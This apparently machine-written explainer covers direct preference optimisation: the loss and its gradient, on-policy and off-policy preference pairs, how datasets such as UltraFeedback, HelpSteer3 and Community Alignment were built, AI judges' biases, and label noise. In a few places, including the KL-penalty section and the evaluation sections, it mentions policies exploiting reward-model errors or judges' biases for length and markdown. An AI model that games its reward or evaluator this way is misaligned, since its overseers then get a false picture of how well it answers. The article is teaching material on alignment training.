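# Preference data for direct preference optimisation: on-policy and off-policy pairs, and how pairs are built

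## What is a preference pair, and how does a model learn from it?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the usual way to turn a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, then teaches it to imitate good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer then runs DPO on a dataset of preference pairs.

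A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label marking one as better. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt asking which places to visit in Paris. One response recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises skipping Paris for the French countryside. The annotator, who may be a person or another language model, picks the first, so it is called the chosen response and the second is called the rejected response.

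The label records only which response was preferred, not how much better it is or why. The countryside answer is fluent and might be sound travel advice, but it doesn't answer the question. From this pair alone, a model could as easily learn to avoid mentioning the countryside as to answer what the user asked. Only a large number of pairs can separate the two, so what the model learns depends a good deal on which pairs the dataset contains.

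### From comparisons to a loss

The mathematics starts with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin toss. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better response, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts: adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

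RLHF uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, so that its scores predict the annotators' choices. They then train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

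Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training, usually straight after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and is zero when the two are identical. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the KL penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes, which the policy would otherwise learn to exploit. The constant $\beta$ sets how strong this penalty is.

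This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, it equals

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it sums over every text the model could write.

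Rafailov and colleagues got round this by turning the formula inside out. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is the probability of the annotator's choice, written in terms of two language models and nothing else. The separate reward model has gone. Training consists of adjusting the policy so that the labels in the dataset become as likely as possible, which means minimising the DPO loss:

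$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). The implicit reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive if the policy gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less.

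The gradient shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second bracket moves the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward and small when the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by a wide margin.

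All of this depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which real annotators' preferences may not satisfy. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive, without this assumption, a formula for the policy DPO converges to. The formula depends directly on which responses are used as chosen and rejected.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Guo and colleagues used for DPO, and that partway through training the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one.

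A log-ratio of +2 for the chosen response means the policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write exactly that response, and a log-ratio of −3 for the rejected response means it is about a twentieth as likely to write that one. A response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small changes to each token can add up to a large change for the whole response. Spread over 200 tokens, +2 amounts to each token becoming about 1% more probable.

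Multiplying by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator would then pick the chosen response with probability $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.62$. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)\approx 0.47$. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are the same, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69. The lower loss here shows that the policy has made some progress on this pair.

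The gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5)\approx 0.38$, down from 0.5 at the start, so the pair still affects the update, but less than it did. If the policy had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −0.5, the weight would be 0.62. For the weight to fall to about 0.05, the margin would have to reach 3, which at $\beta=0.1$ requires a gap of 30 between the two log-ratios. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model before a pair stops having much effect on training.

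Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would have produced the same 0.5, and so the same loss and weight. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

### Who wrote the responses, and when

The loss does not specify where $y_w$ and $y_l$ come from. Papers describe their sources as on-policy or off-policy, and as online or offline. They often treat these as one distinction, but Guo and colleagues treat them as two.

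The terms on-policy and off-policy describe who or what wrote the responses. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, or from a recent checkpoint (a saved copy) of it. Off-policy responses come from people, other models or a much earlier version of the same model. The terms offline, iterative and online describe when the pairs are made. In offline training, all the pairs exist before training begins and, as *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes it, nobody can go back to the source of preferences for more labels. Iterative training makes new pairs between rounds, and online training samples and labels new pairs throughout.

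| How the pairs arise | Timing | Authorship |
|---|---|---|
| People or other models write every response before training | Offline | Off-policy throughout |
| The starting model writes every response before training | Offline | On-policy at the first step, less so at each later one |
| The latest checkpoint writes new responses between rounds | Iterative | On-policy as each round begins, drifting within it |
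| The current model writes new responses at every step | Online | On-policy throughout |

The confusion arises when the starting model writes all the responses. For example, in *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on AI agents for long research tasks, the developers had their SFT model attempt each task several times. They paired each of the two best-scoring attempts with each of the two worst, and dropped any pair whose chosen attempt did not score strictly higher. That left about 21,000 pairs for ordinary offline DPO. At the first update, the policy is the SFT model, so the pairs contain its own outputs. Each update then changes the policy, but the dataset stays the same.

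Guo and colleagues call this a gradual distribution shift. When a different model wrote the data, there is also an initial shift, present before training starts. As evidence of the initial shift, they showed that GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, assigned clearly lower probability to summaries sampled from Google's PaLM 2-S than to its own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) repeated the comparison on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. All the starting models it tested tended to assign higher probability to their own responses than to the dataset's.

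Papers define "on-policy" and "off-policy" differently. Under Guo and colleagues' strict definition, data from the starting model become off-policy as soon as training changes the model, whereas Pan and colleagues count samples from recent checkpoints as on-policy. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "off-policy" for responses from the model before training and "offline" for the original dataset. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) merges the two distinctions, using "online" for samples from the policy and "offline" for fixed samples from the reference model. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) counts any response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, so an answer written by a person could qualify. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about "off-policy data" without contradicting each other. Comparing them safely requires knowing which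 model produced the text and at what point in training.

### Why the question arises for DPO

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning with a reward model has to draw responses from the policy, because its objective is an average over those responses. PPO and REINFORCE, the two reinforcement-learning algorithms that Tajwar and colleagues compare with DPO, generate responses from the current model, score them with the reward model, and update the model. Their data are therefore on-policy, though some responses may come from a version of the model that is a few updates old.

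The DPO loss is an average over a dataset of preference pairs. Each training step computes the log-probabilities of a pair's two stored responses under both the policy and the reference model, then uses these four values to adjust the policy's parameters. The policy generates no text during training, which is much of the reason DPO takes little compute, but it also means that nobody inspects the policy's new outputs until training is over. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) points out that training uses responses from the reference model, while in use the policy generates its own. If the policy drifts towards a bad habit that appears in no stored pair, the loss has no term that penalises it.

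The derivation does not show whether this matters, because it holds for any two responses to a prompt, whoever wrote them. Tajwar and colleagues point out that the various preference-training methods would in theory all arrive at the same best policy, given unlimited computation and data covering every possible response. In practice nobody has either, and a policy trained on some tens of thousands of pairs must extrapolate to everything else. It seems reasonable to expect better extrapolation when the pairs are close to what the policy actually writes, but this expectation is not evidence. Such pairs may also contain no responses much better than those the policy already produces.

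Reinforcement learning doesn't entirely avoid the mismatch either, but there it affects the reward model rather than the policy. The reward model has usually learned from a fixed set of comparisons, often between another model's responses, and then has to score text that looks less and less like those responses. Guo and colleagues make this point, and Tajwar and colleagues even class such training as a kind of offline learning.

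Developers can also run DPO online, using responses sampled from the model as it trains. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, they generate several responses per prompt from the current policy, score them with a reward model, pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, apply the DPO loss, and repeat with new responses. This brings back the reward model that DPO had made unnecessary and adds the computation needed to generate text. Whether the results justify the extra computation depends partly on how one measures them.

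### How researchers measure the result

The most common benchmark in this literature is AlpacaEval 2. The tested model answers 805 fixed instructions, and a language model prompted to act as a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Both the judge and the baseline are versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions.

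Raw win rates favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. To correct for this, the paper uses a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model's answers had both answers been equally long. With this correction, the same change in prompts moved the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement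 was short of conventional significance (p = 0.07).

Correcting for length matters particularly for DPO. One DPO-trained model on the leaderboard, a version of Mistral from the company Snorkel, gave answers about 28% longer than the baseline's. Controlling for length lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped it eight places in the ranking. Uncorrected win rates from before 2024 are therefore suspect.

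Judges' scores also depend on features other than length. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) made a DPO-trained model's answers worse in different ways before GPT-4o mini judged them. Making one important fact in each answer wrong lowered the score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic without changing the facts lowered it by 96%.

That judge dates from 2024, and some of the biases reported in earlier work have since weakened. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 and found almost no remaining preference for whichever answer came first, a bias that earlier work had stressed. The preference for length now varies between judges: Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. Formatting had the largest effect. Given the same content as plain prose and as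 markdown (headings, bullets, bold type), four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, against 57% for two human annotators. The standard length-controlled win rate corrects only for length, so a model that has learned from its preference pairs to use more bullet points may score higher without answering any better. Dubois and colleagues note that adding terms to the same regression could correct for other biases.

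Benchmark averages don't depend on a judge, because they measure how often a model correctly answers questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics or general knowledge. They can differ sharply from judges' verdicts. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models and found a correlation of only 0.40 between HELM, a collection of such tests, and Arena-Hard, a judge-based benchmark. Both can be right, because a test of factual recall is little use for judging whether an answer is clear or kind. A method that raises win rates but leaves benchmark averages unchanged has probably changed how the model writes more than what it knows.

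Some papers report the average score a reward model gives to the trained model's answers. This measure is inexpensive and precise, but it is the easiest to game, because the same reward model has often labelled the training pairs. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model trained against a biased judge may learn to exploit the bias instead of improving. To guard against this, Guo and colleagues labelled with one model, PaLM 2-L, and evaluated with another, Gemini Pro, each of which agreed with human choices about 70% of the time. They also had people rate the outputs. A second judge gives only partial protection, because different judges can share a bias. Soumik found the same bias towards markdown in models from Google, Anthropic and Meta.

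## Where do the responses in preference data come from?

The two responses in a preference pair mostly come from one of three sources: the developer's current model, whose answers people compare; a pool of other models, which answers each prompt; or the model being trained, which answers the same prompt several times. These sources differ in cost, in how varied the responses are, and in how similar the responses are to what the trained model would write itself.

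### People compare the current model's answers

Human comparisons of responses were used to train reward models before DPO existed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. But the pairs overlap, because each of nine responses appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses came from OpenAI's SFT models and some from later versions trained with PPO, so the data was close to on-policy at the time.

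In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model that offered two responses at every turn. Workers picked the more helpful and honest response in helpfulness conversations, and the more harmful one in red-teaming conversations, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour.

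The collection ran in three stages:

- The starting model supplied 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones.
- Another 52,000 and 2,000 came from rejection sampling, in which the system typically generated 16 responses and used a reward model to choose which to show.
- The last 22,000, all about helpfulness, came from models that Anthropic had trained on the feedback so far and replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

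The last stage added many more high-quality responses, as measured by Anthropic's own reward models. Bai and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers probably improved during the project too. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data.

Meta did the same on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, collected in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated how strongly they preferred their choice. To make the responses more diverse, Meta took the two from different variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Before each new round of training, Meta gathered comparisons from the latest model to keep its reward model accurate.

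For the next generation, Llama 3, Meta used such comparisons directly in DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds in which annotators compared responses from two different models and sometimes edited the better one. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO so that the pairs would resemble the current policy's responses. It also discarded pairs that annotators had rated as nearly equal. The pairs were still only approximately on-policy, because they came from the best models of earlier rounds, some of them specialised in code or in languages other than English, and because annotators had partly rewritten some of the responses.

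The main drawback of human labelling is the time it takes people. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds of it as effective but expensive and slow. The data also become outdated. Researchers still use Anthropic's public dataset, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) uses it as its main training and evaluation benchmark. Comparisons that were nearly on-policy for Anthropic's model in 2022 are off-policy for any model trained on them today.

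Human annotators can compare responses that all come from models other than the one being trained. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used responses from 17 such models, with two different models answering each prompt. The prompts came from public collections of real conversations with chatbots. The dataset, released by NVIDIA, contains 40,476 comparisons covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English.

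Three to five people judged each comparison on a six-point scale, which ran from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and programming annotators needed work experience. Wang and colleagues dropped any comparison for which someone had marked neither response as valid. For each remaining comparison, they kept the three judgments that agreed most and averaged them, or discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. This process is expensive. After the discards, the dataset rests on more than 121,000 individual judgments from a workforce of over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The labels are unusually consistent, and the responses come from many model families. But a developer who trains a new model on these pairs is still training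 it off-policy, as they would be with machine-labelled pairs.

### A pool of other models answers each prompt

A developer who takes responses from other models can save more money by also replacing the human annotators. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced them with GPT-4. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, conversations people had shared from ChatGPT, and a wide range of language tasks.

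For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. If the best answers had always come from one family, a model trained on the data might have learned that family's style instead of what made the answers good. With a large and a small version of Llama 2 in the pool, similar wording can appear in both better and worse answers. The researchers also added a randomly chosen principle to the instructions for each response, to get different behaviour from the same model.

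This produced 255,864 responses. GPT-4 rated the four responses to each prompt together, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and giving a written reason for each score. Rating them together was meant to keep the scores consistent. Four scored responses allow up to six pairs per prompt, and Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs in total.

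Cui and colleagues argue that AI feedback is cheaper and easier to expand than human feedback, though GPT-4's judgements also contain errors. Later researchers could use the data without paying to collect it. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise describes off-policy data as more diverse, and as generally easier to obtain because public datasets already exist.

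The responses vary widely in quality and style, but starting models tend to assign them lower probability than their own responses, as the earlier comparison on UltraFeedback prompts showed. A fixed pool also becomes outdated. UltraFeedback's best answers come from models from 2023, and a newer model may already write better ones.

Licences can also be a problem. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of datasets with GPT-4 labels. Some developers therefore build their own pools from models with permissive licences. A pool can contain as few as two models. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes pairs from a larger and a smaller version of Qwen3. Other developers mix responses from outside models with responses from their own, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its Tülu 3 models.

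### The model being trained answers several times

Sampling from the trained model removes the initial distance. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, used this approach for two open Japanese models, one with 8.6 billion parameters and one with 32.1 billion. They took most of their prompts at random from the SFT data and added a set of safety prompts. The procedure then ran as follows:

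1. The SFT model answered each prompt four times at temperature 1.0, which leaves its word probabilities unaltered. A second setting, top-p of 0.95, cut off the least likely words at each step.
2. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that had also written most of the SFT answers. It scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or, on the safety prompts, from 1 to 5 for safety.
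3. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. If several tied for lowest, up to two of them could serve as rejected responses.
4. A helpfulness pair survived only if the best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. A safety pair needed a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1.
5. Liu and colleagues dropped every pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other in tokens, so that the model would not learn simply to write longer answers.

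Suppose the four responses to a prompt score 9, 8, 6 and 5. The responses scoring 9 and 5 form a pair, unless their lengths differ too much, as with 400 and 700 tokens (a ratio of 1.75). Scores of 9, 9, 9 and 8 produce no pair because the gap between the best and worst is too small. Scores of 6, 4, 3 and 2 also produce no pair, because the best score is too low.

The filters therefore favour prompts on which the model sometimes does well and sometimes badly. This may explain why one source of mathematics prompts yielded 5,000 pairs for the smaller model when the model reasoned briefly but only 874 when it reasoned at length. With more reasoning, its four attempts may more often have been equally good.

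Each model needed its own dataset, with 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Since a prompt can yield at most two pairs, the smaller model's dataset required generating and scoring at least 309,000 responses. This takes a lot of computation but no annotators, and using an open-weight judge avoids the licence problem. Liu and colleagues exclude any dataset they find was built with models whose terms might restrict later use, which would rule out UltraFeedback.

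The number of candidates sampled per prompt depends on the budget. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about images, drew 32. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one is very good or very bad, but they all still come from the same model.

Apart from the usual drift during training, these pairs lack variety. A model's answers to one prompt often differ only slightly, so developers have to filter them. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), a project on helping people reframe how they explain events, sampled at temperature 0.9, required a minimum gap in scores, and removed responses that overlapped almost word for word. Filtering cannot add kinds of answers that the model never gave.

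### When the candidates are too alike

Preference data can miss what annotators want when none of the candidate responses offers it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate is secular, annotators who wanted a religious reply can only choose between secular ones, so their labels reflect some smaller difference between those replies.

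In a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each person chose between responses to everyday prompts. Most choices were between responses with contrasting values on one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy ("self-expression"). People's preferences varied widely in every country. Nearly all the English answers from 21 language models expressed secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

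Drawing more samples in the usual way did little to fix this. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four responses included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help either, because more random word choice need not change the values an answer expresses.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which generates the candidates together so that an answer of one kind makes another of that kind less likely. They did this by prompting a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%, although the prompt mentions neither kind.

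They then tested whether the extra variety helps training. Using prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations about values, they compared three sets of candidates: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. A judge based on GPT-4o picked the response that better fitted a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on the results with DPO and other methods. Models trained on either of the first two sets beat the original models about as often as chance, while those trained on negatively correlated samples won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

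The same judge labelled the pairs and scored the trained models, so these win rates may overstate how much difference a person would notice. But all three sets had the same judge, so the difference between them is still good evidence that the candidate responses were the problem. It also shows that even a pool of 21 models can produce responses that differ in skill and style but reflect the same values.

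The method probably makes the data less on-policy, even though the model writes every response. DPO calculates a response's probability given the user's ordinary prompt, without the request for diverse values, and under that prompt the model might almost never give the religious answer. UltraFeedback's added principles raise the same issue. The gain in variety clearly outweighed any such drawback in this experiment, where the aim was to teach the model values it rarely expressed. That could change when the aim is to make a model better at what it already does.

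Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary response from Llama. Labelling these varied responses still meant paying people between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

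| Source of the responses | Labeller | Distance from the policy | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent versions of the developer's own model, in rounds | Paid annotators | Small while the data are fresh; large for anyone who reuses them later | Reward models, and DPO at companies that can afford repeated collection |
| Outside models, as in HelpSteer3-Preference | Several people per pair, including specialists | Usually large | Reward models |
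| Outside models, as in UltraFeedback | A judge model | Usually large | Low-cost offline DPO and research comparisons |
| Several samples from the model being trained, as for LLM-jp-4 | A judge model or reward model | None at the first step, then growing | DPO on a dataset made for one model |
| One model prompted for diverse values, as in Community Alignment | Paid annotators in several countries | Probably larger than for ordinary samples, even for the model that wrote them | Learning preferences that differ between people |

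## Who decides which response is better, and what do wrong labels do?

Labels come from people, prompted judges and reward models. A judge follows written instructions and can output reasons for its verdict. A reward model outputs only a number, but it runs quickly and uses little compute, which suits online training. A developer can redirect a judge by rewriting its prompt, but changing a reward model requires new training data.

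### How AI feedback works

Using prompted models as labellers goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People still labelled responses for helpfulness, but a language model labelled them for harmlessness. For each pair, the model's prompt included a principle from a written list (the "constitution"), and the model chose the response that fitted it better. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human ones for summaries and dialogue, and found that reinforcement learning worked about equally well with either. Both projects trained reward models on the AI labels, a step that DPO skips.

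The procedure usually has four steps:

1. The developer writes a rubric. The one that Liu and colleagues used for helpfulness covered usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. It also told the judge not to penalise differences in the length of the model's reasoning and to look mainly at the final answer.
2. The judge scores each response separately or compares two directly, formats that *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison. Sixteen responses need 16 scores but 120 comparisons to cover every pair. Scores are cheaper, but they often tie.
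3. When comparing, the judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a project on making a small model's text sound more like speech, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders about 80% of the time. The developers kept only those pairs, 307 out of 382.
4. The developer averages the results. Lee and colleagues took the probability that the judge gave to each answer and averaged it over the two orders. If a judge gives a response a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%, which is hardly a preference at all.

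Averaging over more runs or more judges reduces random error, but not a shared bias.

### How often labellers agree

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects error rates from earlier work. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, AI judges did about as well as people, with error rates of 15–34% compared with 19–37%. Lee and colleagues' AI labels were wrong on 22% of summaries and nearly 30% of dialogues. Reward models had error rates of 21–27% on summaries and about 36% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data.

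Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, but a recent small test gave a similar result. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared 96 pairs of answers and judged the two answers equally good in 39. On the other 57 pairs, they agreed with the judge's ranking 41 times, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59–82%). Better judges may not agree with people much more often if people disagree among themselves.

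Where a question has a right answer, it makes more sense to measure accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and judges on 1,865 prompts, mostly by having them pick the one good response out of four. The best reward model, from Skywork, averaged 84.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Gemini did better on mathematics, however, with 89.8% against 77.6%. Both scored below 67% at judging whether a response obeyed a precise instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". A few lines of code would label responses to that kind of prompt more accurately than either model.

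### Biases that agreement rates hide

Two judges can agree with people equally often but have different effects on a policy trained on their labels. One might make scattered mistakes while the other errs whenever the worse response is longer. In Soumik's tests, judges varied in their preference for length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that a Skywork reward model lacked the length bias of the three other models it examined, and warned that choosing a judge by its agreement with people can conceal such differences.

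Judges may also favour text from models related to them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the students against each other.

The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, its average is 50%, and the 10-point excess is 20% of that average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. It was 23.6% for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias isn't universal.

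For GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. It was 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same company. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small trained classifier identified which student had written an answer 82% of the time. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the bias is a response to style.

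Li and colleagues also tested DPO, using the large models only to label pairs and starting the student from human-written data. The score was then 5.2%. Training on a judge's labels seems to pass on much less of its preferences than imitating its text does, though some effect remains. Versions of GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judge AlpacaEval 2, so training on UltraFeedback may slightly inflate win rates on that benchmark. This matters less when comparing two methods that used the same labels.

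In a pool of responses from different models, a judge can prefer one because a model related to the judge wrote it. On-policy pairs probably avoid this bias because the policy wrote both responses.

### What a wrong label does to DPO

Suppose that annotators would choose the better of two responses with probability $p$, and that a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are then flipped at random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) shows that the policy DPO converges to satisfies

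$$\sigma(m)=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p),$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. With $p=0.8$ and $\eta=0.2$, the better response wins $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$ of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% win rate implies a reward difference of $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$, and a 68% win rate implies only 0.75. At $\beta=0.1$, the gap between log-ratios that DPO aims for falls from 13.9 to 7.5.

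The same formula can be written as

$$\sigma(m)-\tfrac12=(1-2\eta)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Flipping 20% of labels therefore shrinks the better response's lead over 50% from 30 percentage points to 18, and flipping 40% shrinks it to 6. Random flips never reverse the preference if the flip rate $\eta$ is below 50%, so with unlimited data the policy would still learn which response is better, but it would move less far towards it. The smaller lead is harder to detect when data is limited. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, so flipping 20% of labels requires about 2.8 times as many comparisons, and flipping 40% requires 25 times as many.

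Flipped pairs also have a large effect on each update. If the policy has learned a margin of 3 in favour of the better response, a correctly labelled pair has a gradient weight of about 0.05 and a flipped pair has a weight of 0.95, about 20 times as large. If correct labels would always favour the better response but a fifth of labels are flipped, the opposing updates balance at a margin of 1.39. At that margin, four correct pairs with a weight of 0.2 each offset one flipped pair with a weight of 0.8.

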